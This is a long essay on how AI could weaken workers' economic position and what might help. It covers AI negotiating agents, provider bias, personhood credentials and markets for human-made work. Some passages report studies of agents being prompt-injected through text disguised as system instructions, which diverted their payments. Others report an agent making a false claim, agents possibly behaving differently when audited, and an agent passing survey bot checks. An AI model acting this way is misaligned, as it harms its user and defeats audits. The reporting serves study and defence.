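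Hazra and colleagues cite a study that suggests how large such losses could be. Online job posts for writing and coding fell by 21% after ChatGPT appeared, and posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators appeared. A freelance writer earning $40,000 a year who lost work in the same proportion would earn $8,400 less a year, more than five times the one-time payment an author receives for a book in the Anthropic settlement.

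Nobody has published an estimate of how much recordings of experts at work speed up automation. Developers could measure this with the test suggested earlier for workers' corrections. If the recordings made little difference, experts could sell them without much harm to their colleagues. But if they sped up automation a lot, a profession could collectively withhold them and ask for a royalty on the model's use instead of an hourly fee. It would have to organise before too many of its members had sold their recordings. In the United States it might also need a change in the law, because antitrust rules exempt employees' unions but generally not self-employed people who agree on a price.

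## AI agents that bargain and invest for individuals

An expert who sells recordings of her work usually negotiates alone with a company that knows what other experts have accepted. An AI representative, meaning an AI agent that advises, bargains or invests for one person, could reduce this disadvantage. It could compare the offer with others, estimate how much pay she might lose once an AI trained on the recordings can do her job, and ask for a royalty instead of a fee.

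In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, Ryan Greenblatt proposes that everyone have an AI representative that advises them, acts on their instructions and invests their money as competitively as anyone else's. It would also warn people who are losing influence, for instance when shareholders no longer really control a company or voters are about to lose control of their government. It should tell users when they seem to be making a mistake by their own standards, unless they have asked it not to. Greenblatt thinks this would mostly solve the problem if people got representatives while they still had power to use, but he is unsure whether good ones will arrive that early. Drago and Laine had already proposed what Greenblatt agrees is the same idea, under the name "alignment to the user".

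Investing helps only people who have something to invest. At a return of 5% a year, it takes $1.24 million to earn $62,000, the median full-time US wage used earlier. If an agent raised the return to 8%, $775,000 would be enough, but someone with $10,000 would gain only an extra $300 a year. Agents also could not help everyone beat the market, because investors as a group earn the market return minus their costs. Agents could still steer people away from high fees, scams and panic selling. Bargaining matters to more people, and researchers have begun to test how well agents do it.

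### One purchase, from instructions to settlement

Suppose a courier needs a used van and has $12,000. With an agent on each side, the purchase could go like this:

1. The courier tells her agent what she needs. The agent has to ask about things she might not mention, such as the height limit in her car park.
2. The agent searches the listings and contacts dealers' agents. It has to rank the vans by her needs, even if one dealer pays the agent's provider for customers.
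3. The two agents negotiate. Hers has to see through false claims, ignore instructions hidden in the dealer's messages and keep her budget secret.
4. Her agent pays. The payment system has to check that she authorised this agent to spend this much, and the dealer may want proof that the agent acts for a real person.
5. She collects the van. If it is not what the dealer's agent described, she needs a way to get her money back.

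Engineers already have a workable way to limit what agents can buy. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a payment protocol that Google developed with over 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. The protocol uses "mandates", which are cryptographically signed statements of what an agent may buy. A payment system can refuse any purchase that goes beyond the mandate.

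This is safer than writing the limit into the agent's instructions. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested buyer agents that had been told to reject any price above their budget. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, broke this rule in 11.8% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, and the stronger models in 3% or fewer. A mandate would have stopped those payments, but it cannot stop an agent from paying $12,000 for a van worth $9,000 if that price is within its limit.

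Settlement is less advanced. In *From Augmentation to Reconstruction*, Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues (2026) argue that people will not give agents much authority until it is clear who is liable for mistakes and how users can challenge them. They consider such gaps a bigger obstacle to agent-run markets than limits on what the agents can do.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) may be the most realistic test of the whole process so far, because real people traded their own belongings. In December 2025, Anthropic's AI, Claude, interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each had a $100 budget. Their agents then posted listings, haggled and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, all without consulting them. The employees met to exchange the goods.

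Anthropic ran the market four times, but only one version's deals counted. In two versions, including that one, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. For the same item, sellers with Opus received $2.68 more on average than sellers with Haiku, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less than buyers with Haiku. The median price was $12. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

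The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. They then compared their results from all four versions without knowing which model had acted for them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a difference that could easily be chance. Perhaps a couple of dollars mattered less to them than which items they got. But if people cannot spot a worse agent when comparing results side by side, they are unlikely to spot one in ordinary life, where they see only one result.

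Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference for Anthropic's employees. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had asked for higher prices in the first place. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) found that style mattered in a competition between agents that ran on prompts people had submitted. Warm agents generally did better, and dominant ones claimed more of the value in the deals they reached. The results may differ because the contestants were trying to write winning prompts, while Anthropic's employees mentioned their preferences in a short interview.

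Those interviews lasted less than ten minutes, and the agents had to guess a lot. One bought its user the exact model of snowboard he already owned. Another falsely claimed to have just moved house. Even so, 46% of participants said they would pay for such a service.

Anthropic acknowledges that the participants were volunteers in a friendly market and that Opus may have looked stronger than it was if it picked better opportunities. The company also profits if customers believe its larger models are worth paying for.

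### What a weaker agent costs

At the measured gap of $2.45 per item, someone who buys 100 things a year in a market like this one would pay $245 more with an agent as good as Haiku than with Opus. The gap is about 12.2% of the average price, $20.05. If that percentage held for more expensive goods, which nobody has shown, she would lose about $1,220 on every $10,000 she spent.

She should therefore pay for the better model if it adds less than $2.45 to the cost of each purchase. But sellers can make the same calculation. If a buyer and a seller both switch from Haiku to Opus, the price rises by only 23 cents ($2.68 − $2.45), and both now pay for a larger model.

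Better agents might still create value by finding trades that weaker ones miss. In the mixed versions, people with Opus closed about two more deals than people with Haiku, but some of those may have been deals that Haiku's users lost to them. The all-Opus market produced 186 deals, slightly fewer than the average of about 196 across the four versions (782 in total).

#### Sellers lose more than buyers

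In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, agents bargained over real cars, electronics and houses in a simulation. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the estimated wholesale cost. The researchers compared deals between two copies of a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, with deals in which a weaker model replaced one of them:

| Weaker model | Extra paid when it was the buyer | Revenue lost when it was the seller |
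|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1% | 7% |

All of these models are now old, and no users were there to notice a bad deal. The difference between buyers and sellers still matters here, because a worker negotiating her pay is a seller. If the same percentages applied to a freelancer earning $40,000, a weaker agent would cost her between $2,800 and $5,600 a year. Selling labour differs from selling a used car, so these figures are only a rough indication of what might be at stake.

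Agents also bargained less when their users had more money. The average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller with the largest budget than with the smallest. Some agents revealed their budget when the seller asked, and then paid more than the retail price. The courier could protect herself by putting her $12,000 limit in the payment mandate and telling her agent only about a lower target.

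#### The best model may not get the best deal

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated bargaining in supply chains and found that more capable models created more value for the two sides to share. When models from different companies met, however, a model's developer predicted its share of that value better than its capability did. Google's Gemini captured 67% of the value as a buyer, while the best Qwen model, from Alibaba, kept 27% as a seller. A person choosing an agent would therefore need to know how it performs in her role as buyer or seller, which general rankings of AI models do not show.

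The benefits of an AI agent may even go to people other than its user. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) let people in a trading game use an AI as an adviser, a coach or a delegate that acted for them. Offers made with AI help created more combined value for the two traders than offers people made alone. Yet in the games with delegates, people who did not use one gained more on average than those who did. Weaker players may have been more willing to delegate, which would explain part of this gap. The result eases the worry that agents will exploit people who don't have them, but it also weakens the case for paying for one.

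### A market where the first offer wins

Bansal and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built a simulated market to study what happens when many agents search, talk and pay. In its larger version, 100 customers' agents looked for a meal or a contractor among 300 businesses. Each customer wanted certain items and certain features, such as outdoor seating, and the researchers scored a purchase as

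utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. The value is twice the average price of the items, so if a meal normally costs $15, an agent that finds a suitable one for $12 earns its customer $30 − $12 = $18. An agent that pays $12 at a restaurant without the outdoor seating she required loses her $12.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when a perfect search tool showed them the three best matches. With a more realistic search, the leading models still did better than a shopper who chose the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes. Customers gain here because agents can easily ask questions that people would not bother to phone about.

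When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total utility fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many the search returned.

The agents also tended to take the first offer they received. When three offers arrived one after another, they chose the first 60% to 100% of the time and the third almost never. In such a market, a business gains more from answering quickly than from improving its food or lowering its prices. A self-employed cook with a slow agent would lose customers to a chain with a fast one. The market's operator could fix this by holding all offers for a minute and presenting them together. That should work reasonably well, because the leading models showed little preference for any position in a list of search results.

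The researchers then let businesses cheat with fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors and text disguised as system instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models were more vulnerable, and the disguised instructions often diverted all their payments to the cheating business. Newer models may resist these particular tactics, but dishonest sellers will also have newer models to write new ones. People who rely on a small, cheap agent would probably be the main victims.

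### Whose side the agent is on

Agents in these experiments got bad deals by mistake, but a commercial agent might also get them because its provider earns money from the other side. Trustees and lawyers have a fiduciary duty, which legally requires them to put their clients' interests first. According to *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), conversational AI currently owes its users no such duty. It could favour an advertiser without telling the user. An agent with a fiduciary duty would have to disclose the conflict of interest, remove it or turn down the job.

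The conflict can come from the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that companies usually give the AI they deploy and that users do not see. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that secret instructions that work against the user would breach the loyalty the law expects of a human agent. It recommends training AI agents to be loyal to their users except where that would break the law. A commenter on Greenblatt's post worried about this kind of exception because a government could insist that loyalty to its laws come first and then rewrite those laws.

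A conflict of interest can also come from how a company makes money. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that a developer has such a conflict if it shapes its AI to keep people using it, whether or not anyone comes to harm. Correcting the AI's behaviour does not remove the conflict, because the company still has the same interest when it makes its next decision. The paper proposes that staff who make decisions affecting users be shielded from commercial pressure.

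Gwern (2025), in *Guardian Angels*, suggests making agents loyal by giving each person a model that learns continuously from her corrections until it emulates her values. Such a model would be harder to hijack than an assistant that obeys whoever writes the prompt, because a hidden instruction to send her passwords to a stranger would make no sense for someone with her goals. The idea is untested at this scale. It would need the deep fine-tuning access discussed earlier, and a biased base model could still influence the result.

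#### A test for provider bias

A duty of loyalty is hard to enforce if nobody can tell when an agent breaks it. In one of the Microsoft experiments, Bansal and colleagues used a useful way to check: they gave agents three identical businesses and changed only their order in the list. A small model, Qwen3-4B, picked the third one in 57% of restaurant searches and 67% of contractor searches, whereas an unbiased agent would have picked it about a third of the time.

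An auditor could use the same design with two identical offers, one from a company that pays the agent's provider. With 400 choices, the measured share going to that company would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so the auditor could clearly detect a 60% to 40% preference. The auditor should also compare final prices, because an agent could choose fairly between sellers and then bargain less hard with those that pay its provider.

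This test would miss an agent that behaves well only when it detects an audit, or one whose bias rarely shows. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) studies the related problem of how an agent's behavior in a negotiation changes when its user is present. Auditors should therefore include negotiations that look unsupervised. Running the agent in a trusted execution environment could confirm that its system prompt is the one the company published.

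### When firms and states have agents too

Even if everyone had a loyal AI agent, those agents would still face the agents of companies and governments. *Gradual Disempowerment* recommends developing AI delegates for people, but Kulveit (2025), one of its authors, doubts that they are enough. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* uses an illustrative split in which people hold 60% of the agency in the world, corporations 20% and states 20%. If individuals get AI representatives, firms and states will surely get them too, and they can spend far more on computing power.

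His split makes it easy to see what matters. If AI multiplies people's agency by *h* and that of firms and states by *f*, people's share becomes

60*h* / (60*h* + 40*f*)

If the agency of people, firms and states all doubles, people keep their 60% share. If people's agency doubles while that of firms and states grows sixfold, people's share falls to 33%, even though each person can do twice as much as before. People lose their majority once *f*, the growth factor for firms and states, is more than 1.5 times *h*, the growth factor for people.

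A big company can already hire better lawyers than the person suing it, but Kulveit argues that both sides currently think with human brains, so a clever individual can sometimes outsmart a corporation. He expects an individual's cheap model to lose to the best one available, running with as much compute as the company is willing to buy. Corporations also have more to gain from switching to AI, because they now have to spread their thinking across many employees, who misunderstand each other and lose information. A company's agents can also share everything they know, whereas the agents of a million individuals each have different goals.

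The advantage from extra compute would depend on the kind of bargain. The weak buyers in the simulation by Zhu and colleagues overpaid by only 1% to 2%, probably in part because both sides knew the retail price. Someone who can check other prices and walk away does not need a brilliant negotiator. People lack that protection in a lawsuit, a redundancy settlement or a pay negotiation with the only large employer in town, so the stronger agent could take much more.

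*Agentic Inequality* (2025) distinguishes between having an agent at all, having a good one and having many. Several proposals would limit the imbalance. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions a public service that provides a decent basic agent for everyone. It also mentions certifying how capable agents are, so that people can have their agents deal only with agents of similar ability. But a tenant cannot refuse to deal with her landlord's agent just because it is more capable than hers. The same paper points out that platforms already have great power over their users, which personal agents could reduce, for example by making it easy to shop elsewhere. Kulveit thinks AI representatives are worth having but cannot replace a state that works to empower its citizens.

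### Bargaining with nothing to sell

The commenter on Greenblatt's post who worried that a government could rewrite the laws also asked what a representative could do for a labourer whom robots outperform at everything. Even with good advice, such a labourer has nothing to bargain with.

The wage ceiling shows how serious this objection is. If *m* is the lowest wage a worker would accept, *c* the cost of the compute that could replace her, and *s* the share of the difference that her agent wins, her pay is

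w = m + s(c − m)

In the earlier insurance example, an AI system could replace an hour of a claims handler's work for $12. If she would accept no less than $10, her hourly pay will fall between $10 and $12, depending on how good her negotiator is. Once better algorithms lower the AI system's cost to $6, her employer will no longer pay the $10 she requires, so even the best negotiator could not get her a deal.

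Even when there are gains to divide, the worker's situation can matter more than her agent's skill. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* found that, among the factors the experiment varied, the patience researchers assigned to each side explained 90% of the differences in how agents divided the gains. Model capability was one of several factors that together explained the other 10%.

Economic theory predicts something similar. In a standard model that Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two sides take turns making offers, and waiting for another round costs each of them something. If a deal one round later is worth only a fraction δ_w of its present value to the worker, and δ_f to the firm, a worker who makes the first offer gets

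(1 − δ_f) / (1 − δ_w δ_f)

of the gains. Suppose delay costs the firm 5% a round. A worker with rent due, who loses 20% a round, gets 21% of the gains. If savings or a guaranteed income let her wait as comfortably as the firm, she gets 51%. Measures that give people money could therefore improve their bargaining more than a better agent would.

#### What representatives could do before then

Greenblatt's answer is mainly about timing. He wants representatives to help people use the jobs, savings and votes they still have before these lose value. A claims handler who can still get $30 an hour could ask for $27 and company shares worth $3. Over a 2,000-hour year, she would build up $6,000 in shares, which she would keep after software replaced her. Her agent would have to recognise that her position is about to weaken, which is harder than negotiating the price of a bicycle.

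The commenter thinks this window may never open. As long as results depend on the user's skill, companies and governments with expert staff will use AI better than anyone else. By the time AI is so good that the user's skill doesn't matter, workers will have lost their bargaining power. The instructions people gave in Project Deal made little difference, which suggests that an unskilled user can already get good results from a good model in simple trades. But opponents in politics and labour disputes try much harder to win.

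A third participant objected that "the powers that be" are not a single group. Politicians and companies compete, and they need allies to change a law. If many groups have capable AI, some will want to protect ordinary people's rights, if only for their own reasons. This makes it less likely that everyone in power will unite to take people's representatives away, but people have allies only as long as someone powerful benefits from the alliance.

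Representatives could also work together. An agent could find 5,000 other tenants of the same landlord in seconds and negotiate a joint position with their agents, which would take human organisers months. People without jobs could still coordinate how they vote and where they spend their money. Kulveit doubts that agents with so many different goals would cooperate as well as a company's agents do. Another commenter fears that billions of agents loyal only to their own users would fail to agree on anything and end up in conflict. Easy communication helps people find a common position but does not stop members from accepting a better private offer, a weakness that also threatens data unions.

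### The gain nobody has measured

Nobody knows how much people would gain in a real market if both sides had agents. Project Deal had no version in which employees traded for themselves, so it could compare strong agents with weak ones but not with people. The other markets with agents on both sides were simulations. Kulveit reports that his research group wanted to study bargaining between unequal AIs but had to cut the work to almost nothing for lack of funding.

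A resale website could run the missing experiment by randomly assigning agents to both sides of a trade, one side or neither. It would also vary the strength of the agents, and record prices, the number of trades, the time people spent and their satisfaction a month later.

The result would show whether even people with weaker agents come out ahead. Suppose that agents add *G* dollars of value to each trade, by saving time or finding a better match, and that buyer and seller would normally share it equally. A buyer whose weaker agent costs her the $2.45 measured in Project Deal gains

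G/2 − 2.45

per purchase, before the cost of running the agent. She is better off than in a market without agents if *G* is more than $4.90. Below that, the agents make her poorer, and judging by the employees in Project Deal, she may not notice.

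## Proving that a market participant is a person

When AI agents bargain for buyers, a woman selling a bicycle may get ten low offers without knowing whether ten people want it. One buyer could have sent nine extra agents to make her doubt what it is worth. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) discusses this trick along with many other uses of false identities. It examines as a remedy the personhood credential, which certifies that its holder is a single real person without revealing who.

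Such a credential has two uses against economic disempowerment. A marketplace could admit only people, so that they do not have to compete with software on price. A government or fund could also pay every person the same amount without paying anyone twice. Payment is much less demanding, because the credential only has to establish that a claimant exists and has not claimed before. A human-only market also requires people to do the work themselves, which a credential cannot prove.

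### From a tax number to an anonymous proof

Adler and colleagues build on the fact that AI cannot pass for a person in the physical world or break modern cryptography. They leave open who should issue the credentials. For example, a government might issue them to people with a tax number, and a translator might want one so that she can sell her work on a human-only website.

1. She enrols by showing evidence that software could not obtain alone, such as a passport she once collected in person.
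2. The issuer checks whether anyone has already used her tax number to get a credential. If not, it marks the number as used, but does not record which credential she receives.
3. Her phone creates a secret key and a matching public key. The public key goes on the issuer's list of valid keys, and the secret key stays on the phone.
4. When she signs up to the website, her phone proves that she knows the secret key for one of the public keys on the list, without revealing which one.
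5. The phone also sends a nullifier, a number it computes from her secret key and the website's name. She always gets the same nullifier on this website, so she cannot open a second account, but a different one everywhere else.
6. The credential expires after a set time, and she has to renew it.

Step 4 uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without telling them anything else. Claus Schnorr published one of the simplest in 1989. The translator's secret key is a number *x*, and her public key is y = gˣ, where *g* is a number everyone knows. The arithmetic wraps round at a very large number, like the hours on a clock, which makes it impractical to work out *x* from *y*. She picks a random number *r* and sends t = gʳ. The website replies with a random number *e*, and she answers with z = r + ex. The website then checks that

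gᶻ = t × yᵉ

Both sides equal *g* to the power *r* + *ex*, so the check succeeds if she knows *x*. The website learns nothing about *x* because *r* hides it. An impostor could pass only by guessing *e* in advance. This version still reveals *y*, which websites could use to track her. A personhood credential therefore needs a longer proof that covers every key on the list and shows that the nullifier comes from the same secret key.

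Even if the issuer and all the websites pooled their records, they could not use the credential to connect her accounts, but they could still recognise her browser or network address. Getting paid could also identify her, because a bank account usually has a name on it.

### Checking that someone has not enrolled before

The cryptography works equally well for someone who has enrolled twice, so the limit of one credential per person depends on the issuer. Adler and colleagues compare three ways to enforce it:

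| Basis of the check | Coverage | Typical errors | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as an iris or fingerprint | Nearly everyone, if they can reach a scanner | Misses someone who returns, or mistakes a newcomer for someone else | The issuer handles body data that people cannot change |
| Government documents | About 850 million people have no official ID | Accepts forgeries, or several documents from one person | The issuer sees an identity document at enrolment |
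| Vouching by people who already have credentials | People with enough contacts in the system | Accepts one person through two separate social circles | The issuer learns who knows whom |

Biometric checks get harder as more people enrol. Suppose a scanner wrongly matches two different people once in ten billion comparisons. It would turn away about 0.2% of honest newcomers with 18 million people in the database, and about 55% with eight billion. The issuer could demand a closer match before refusing anyone, but more people would then manage to enrol twice.

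*BioBind* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) measured that second error for face recognition. People who deliberately changed their appearance got past the check in 1.8% of attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance, someone who tried ten times would get through at least once about 17% of the time, so *BioBind* recommends that staff supervise the scans and limit attempts.

Even with an accurate scanner, someone could get two credentials by starting two enrolments at once, because both searches can correctly find no match. Someone who controls the data she submits might also search the database with her real face but store a blank entry, so the next search would not find her. Wang and colleagues prevent both by rejecting a search result if the database has since changed, and by requiring the search, the stored entry and the credential to come from the same scan. Their prototype blocked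 the attacks they tried, but they have not yet connected it to a full encrypted database.

### What people can use in late 2026

#### World ID

The largest system built for this purpose is World ID, from Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. An "Orb", a metal sphere with cameras, photographs a person's irises and turns them into a code that it compares with earlier codes. Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman-Backed World Turns 3* gives the company's July 2026 figures of over 18 million people verified by Orb, out of 39 million users. The number verified by Orb has tripled in two years but is still only about 0.2% of the world's population.

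World also offers two weaker checks, which Zonebourse's *Sam Altman veut scanner vos yeux pour sauver Internet des IA* describes as a scan of the chip in an identity card and a selfie. These are easier to obtain, but Adler and colleagues warn that AI can fake selfies. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* reports that the full proof still requires an Orb, so someone who can download the app may not be able to get that proof.

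Several governments have stopped the scans. Spain did so in 2024, after complaints that World gave people too little information, scanned minors and did not let people withdraw their consent. By then, about 400,000 people in Spain had accepted a scan in exchange for cryptocurrency worth around €80, according to El País' *World paraliza de nuevo su actividad de escaneado de iris en España* (2026). World reopened in Barcelona in February 2026 but paused again within days, when the data protection agency told it to justify its need for any biometric data.

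Portugal suspended the scans in 2024 for similar reasons, and Hong Kong ordered World to stop that year because it considered the collection excessive. Brazil banned the payments in 2025 because it said they undermined free consent. Brazil's objection matters for economic disempowerment because people without other income would find the payments hardest to refuse.

The Bavarian regulator, which leads oversight of World in the European Union, ordered the company to delete iris codes it had stored without adequate security. Biometric Update's *World does not comply with GDPR, says German regulator* reports that World now splits each code into three pieces held by separate institutions, and has asked a court whether this makes the data anonymous. Rijo (2026), in *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10*, reports that Yoti, which also runs a biometric identity app, stopped offering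 it to new Spanish users after a €950,000 fine, which the company has appealed.

#### National identity wallets

Every EU country has to offer its residents a free digital identity wallet by December 2026. The identity data in the wallet must be unique to one person within that country, and a website can ask for proof that someone holds this data without asking for a name. The wallet comes close to a personhood credential, but *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) identifies two things it lacks.

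Websites can recognise a returning wallet and share information about it with each other. Zero-knowledge proofs would prevent this, and the EU has published specifications for them, but its reference app does not enable them. A wallet can also create a separate pseudonym for each service, but its owner can delete that pseudonym and get another, so a website cannot use it to limit each person to one account.

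Porcelli proposes a partial solution that works with current wallets. One registered issuer checks the wallet and signs a batch of anonymous tokens without seeing them, and the holder spends one at each website she visits. The issuer can limit the tokens per pseudonym, but until wallets limit the number of pseudonyms, someone with five pseudonyms gets five batches. A government that pays its own residents can avoid the problem by asking them to identify themselves, since it already knows who they are. The missing features matter more for private marketplaces and cross-border payments.

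#### Agents with a human owner

A credential can also prove that a real person is behind an AI agent. The bicycle seller could then ignore nine of the ten offers, because the website could detect that one credential holder had sent them all. If an agent cheats, the website can suspend its owner without knowing her name. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that World has begun offering such tools, though there is no public evidence yet of how well they work.

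In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) argues instead that agents should have their own identities and digital wallets and no human owner, because people cannot supervise millions of agents making payments of a fraction of a cent. But if an agent can keep what it earns, no person has to receive any of it. Tying each agent to a human owner at least directs the earnings to a person, although one rich person could own a million agents. A marketplace that limited each credential to five agents would spread the earnings more widely, provided that people did not rent out their allowance.

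### Real people who let AI do the work

Let *p* be the pay for a human-only task, *c* the cost of having an AI do it, and *h* the value of the time a worker would spend doing it. She gains *p* − *h* by doing the task herself and *p* − *c* by giving it to the AI. She therefore gains more by using the AI whenever *c* is less than *h*, even if the task pays well.

She could also rent her credential to someone who runs the AI for her. If the fee is *f* per task, the operator makes

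p − c − f

and the deal is worthwhile for him if p − c is greater than *f*. She prefers it to working if *f* is greater than p − h.

People could profit from letting an AI answer online surveys under their credentials. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that completed surveys for about 5 cents each, when people typically earned about $1.50. It passed 99.8% of the checks meant to catch careless or automated answers. If a survey takes ten minutes and a worker values her time at $6 an hour, she gains 50 cents by answering it herself, after subtracting $1 for her time, and $1.45 by using the agent. An operator could instead pay her $1 to use her credential and still make 45 cents.

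If many people offer their credentials, the fee falls. At a fee of 10 cents, competing operators could offer completed surveys for little more than 15 cents, and someone who needs $1 to make the work worthwhile would leave. The wage ceiling returns in a human-only market, raised only by the rental fee:

p ≤ c + f

Limiting the number of tasks per person would help keep the fee up. If each credential allowed 20 surveys a day, an operator would need 500 people to sell 10,000 a day. Those people would receive some money, but for having a credential rather than for any skill, which would be an inefficient way to give people an income.

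Porcelli accepts that his system cannot distinguish a rented token from one that its owner lets her own software use. Renting has already happened on Idena, which verified people by having them all take a test at the same time: some participants were paid to let others control their keys. Adler and colleagues expect that if a service lets each credential open unlimited accounts, "authentication farms" will emerge, where people pass the personhood check and then hand their accounts to AI.

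#### Evidence from crowd work

On crowd-work platforms, where people do small online tasks for pay, many real workers use AI. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West asked 44 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise medical research. From the workers' keystrokes and wording, they estimated that 33% to 46% had used AI. In a later study on the platform Prolific, they and other colleagues estimated that around 30% had. Asking people not to use AI and making it harder, for instance by disabling copy and paste, roughly halved that share.

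Prolific checks identity documents, so most of these workers were presumably real people, and a personhood credential would have changed little. The results are also old. Those workers mostly had to copy text from a chatbot, but an agent like Westwood's can do the entire task.

When people were asked not to use AI, their summaries contained less of the essential information. A customer who only wants a good summary therefore has no reason to enforce a human-only rule. Researchers studying human opinion do have a reason, as do buyers who will pay more for human work (see the next section).

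#### Making cheating expensive

Credentials can still discourage cheating, because someone who loses her account cannot simply open another. If a ban would cost her *D* in future earnings and the chance of getting caught is *q* per task, using AI pays only if

h − c > q × D

In the survey example, h − c is 95 cents. If the account is worth $100 to her, catching 1% of AI-written surveys would deter her.

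But wrongful bans become more expensive too. An honest worker gains 50 cents per survey, so if more than 0.5% of honest surveys led to a ban, she would lose more on average than she gained. The threat of a ban also fails against someone who never intended to work there. If the website caught 10% of AI-written surveys and refused to pay for those, that person would still make about $13 on average before being banned. An operator who could rent enough credentials could keep replacing the banned ones.

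#### Watching the person work

Websites could instead try to verify the work itself, for example by recording the keystrokes, pauses and corrections someone made while producing it. However, a person can retype an AI's answer, and Westwood's agent already imitated human typing, including mistakes. Porcelli cites research in which agents failed when a website required a realistic sequence of actions, but other research found that adaptive software overcame each new defence within months.

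Repeated face scans would make it harder to rent out a credential to a stranger. World can already check a holder's face on her phone, and Wang and colleagues tie each new scan to the request it answers, so that nobody can reuse an old one. But a holder can still look at the camera herself and let an AI continue working. If a scan takes ten seconds, it costs a worker who values her time at $6 an hour less than 2 cents.

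Supervised workplaces that ban phones, as examination halls do, would be much more reliable. If one supervisor earning $20 an hour watches 20 people, and each desk costs $3 an hour, supervision adds $4 an hour per person. Someone who completes six surveys an hour at $1.50 each earns $9, so her work would cost 44% more. A pharmaceutical company testing how patients understand a warning label might pay that, but most buyers of online tasks probably would not.

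In some trades, workers can show that they are people by being physically present, without a credential. An audience can see a pianist play, and a patient can see who is washing her. Credentials would be most useful for remote work, where people are hardest to supervise.

### When the check excludes someone or the credential is stolen

Paying each person once avoids most of these difficulties, because it does not matter whether she or her software claims the money, but someone who needs the money could get nothing. In an experiment covering 15 million people in the Indian state of Jharkhand, Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar tested a biometric check on people collecting subsidised food. The check alone did not reduce the amount of food that went missing, but people who had not previously registered an ID received 10% less. If a payment to each person replaced wages,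 a failed scan could leave someone with no income.

A thief could also collect the payments. If the issuer has kept no record of who received which credential, it cannot tell which one to cancel. Adler and colleagues suggest short expiry dates, which limit the damage. With monthly payments, a thief could collect up to twelve on a credential that lasts a year, but only one if it lasts a month. But everyone would have to renew more often, and the check could fail at each renewal.

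An issuer can keep enough information to cancel credentials and still protect people's privacy when they use them. *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (2025) describes a zero-knowledge proof that a hidden identity is on the list of valid identities and not on the list of cancelled ones. A stolen iris code is harder to deal with because its owner cannot get a new iris.

An issuer that can cancel a credential also has power over its holder. Porcelli notes that a state could stop someone from getting new tokens by revoking her identity data, though the tokens she already had would work until they expired. Adler and colleagues want several independent issuers so that no single one can shut a person out. But if each issuer gives her a credential, she can claim several times. With three issuers, a fund would pay out 10% more than planned if 5% of people claimed once with each credential.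 A single issuer would prevent these extra payments, but if it wrongly refused 1% of people, they would get nothing.

Issuers could privately check with one another whether someone has already used a particular document. This works only if all issuers rely on the same kind of document, and it does not help people who lack one.

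## Labels for human-made work and what buyers pay for them

A marketplace that keeps software out helps human sellers only if buyers will pay more for what people make. The wage ceiling does not apply where customers want a person to do the work, as spectators do in sport. If buyers can tell who made what and spend enough on this kind of work, people could keep earning even when AI can do everything else.

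### The argument for a relational sector

In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas argues that AI will move spending towards human work, just as tractors moved it away from food. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do today. Food became cheap, but people could eat only so much of it, so they spent the savings on manufactured goods and then on services. Imas cites a 2021 study that attributes over 75% of such shifts to rising incomes and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. If AI makes most goods cheap, people will again become richer, and he expects them to spend more in what he calls the relational sector, where the human provider is part of what the customer is buying.

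His list goes well beyond art and craft to include teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, fitness training, hospitality, religious guidance and live performance, as well as bespoke tailoring and brewing. A person need not do the whole job. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas, who also directs AGI economics at Google DeepMind, gave the example of a doctor who leaves everything to AI except telling patients their diagnosis and supporting them.

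People might eventually have enough of these services too. Imas thinks this will take a long time, because people want some things more when others cannot have them. In experiments he ran with Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that a random group of others could not get it. He and Graelin Mandel then had people bid real money for art prints. Being the only copy, rather than one of many, added 44% to the value of a human-made print but only 21% to the value of an AI-generated one.

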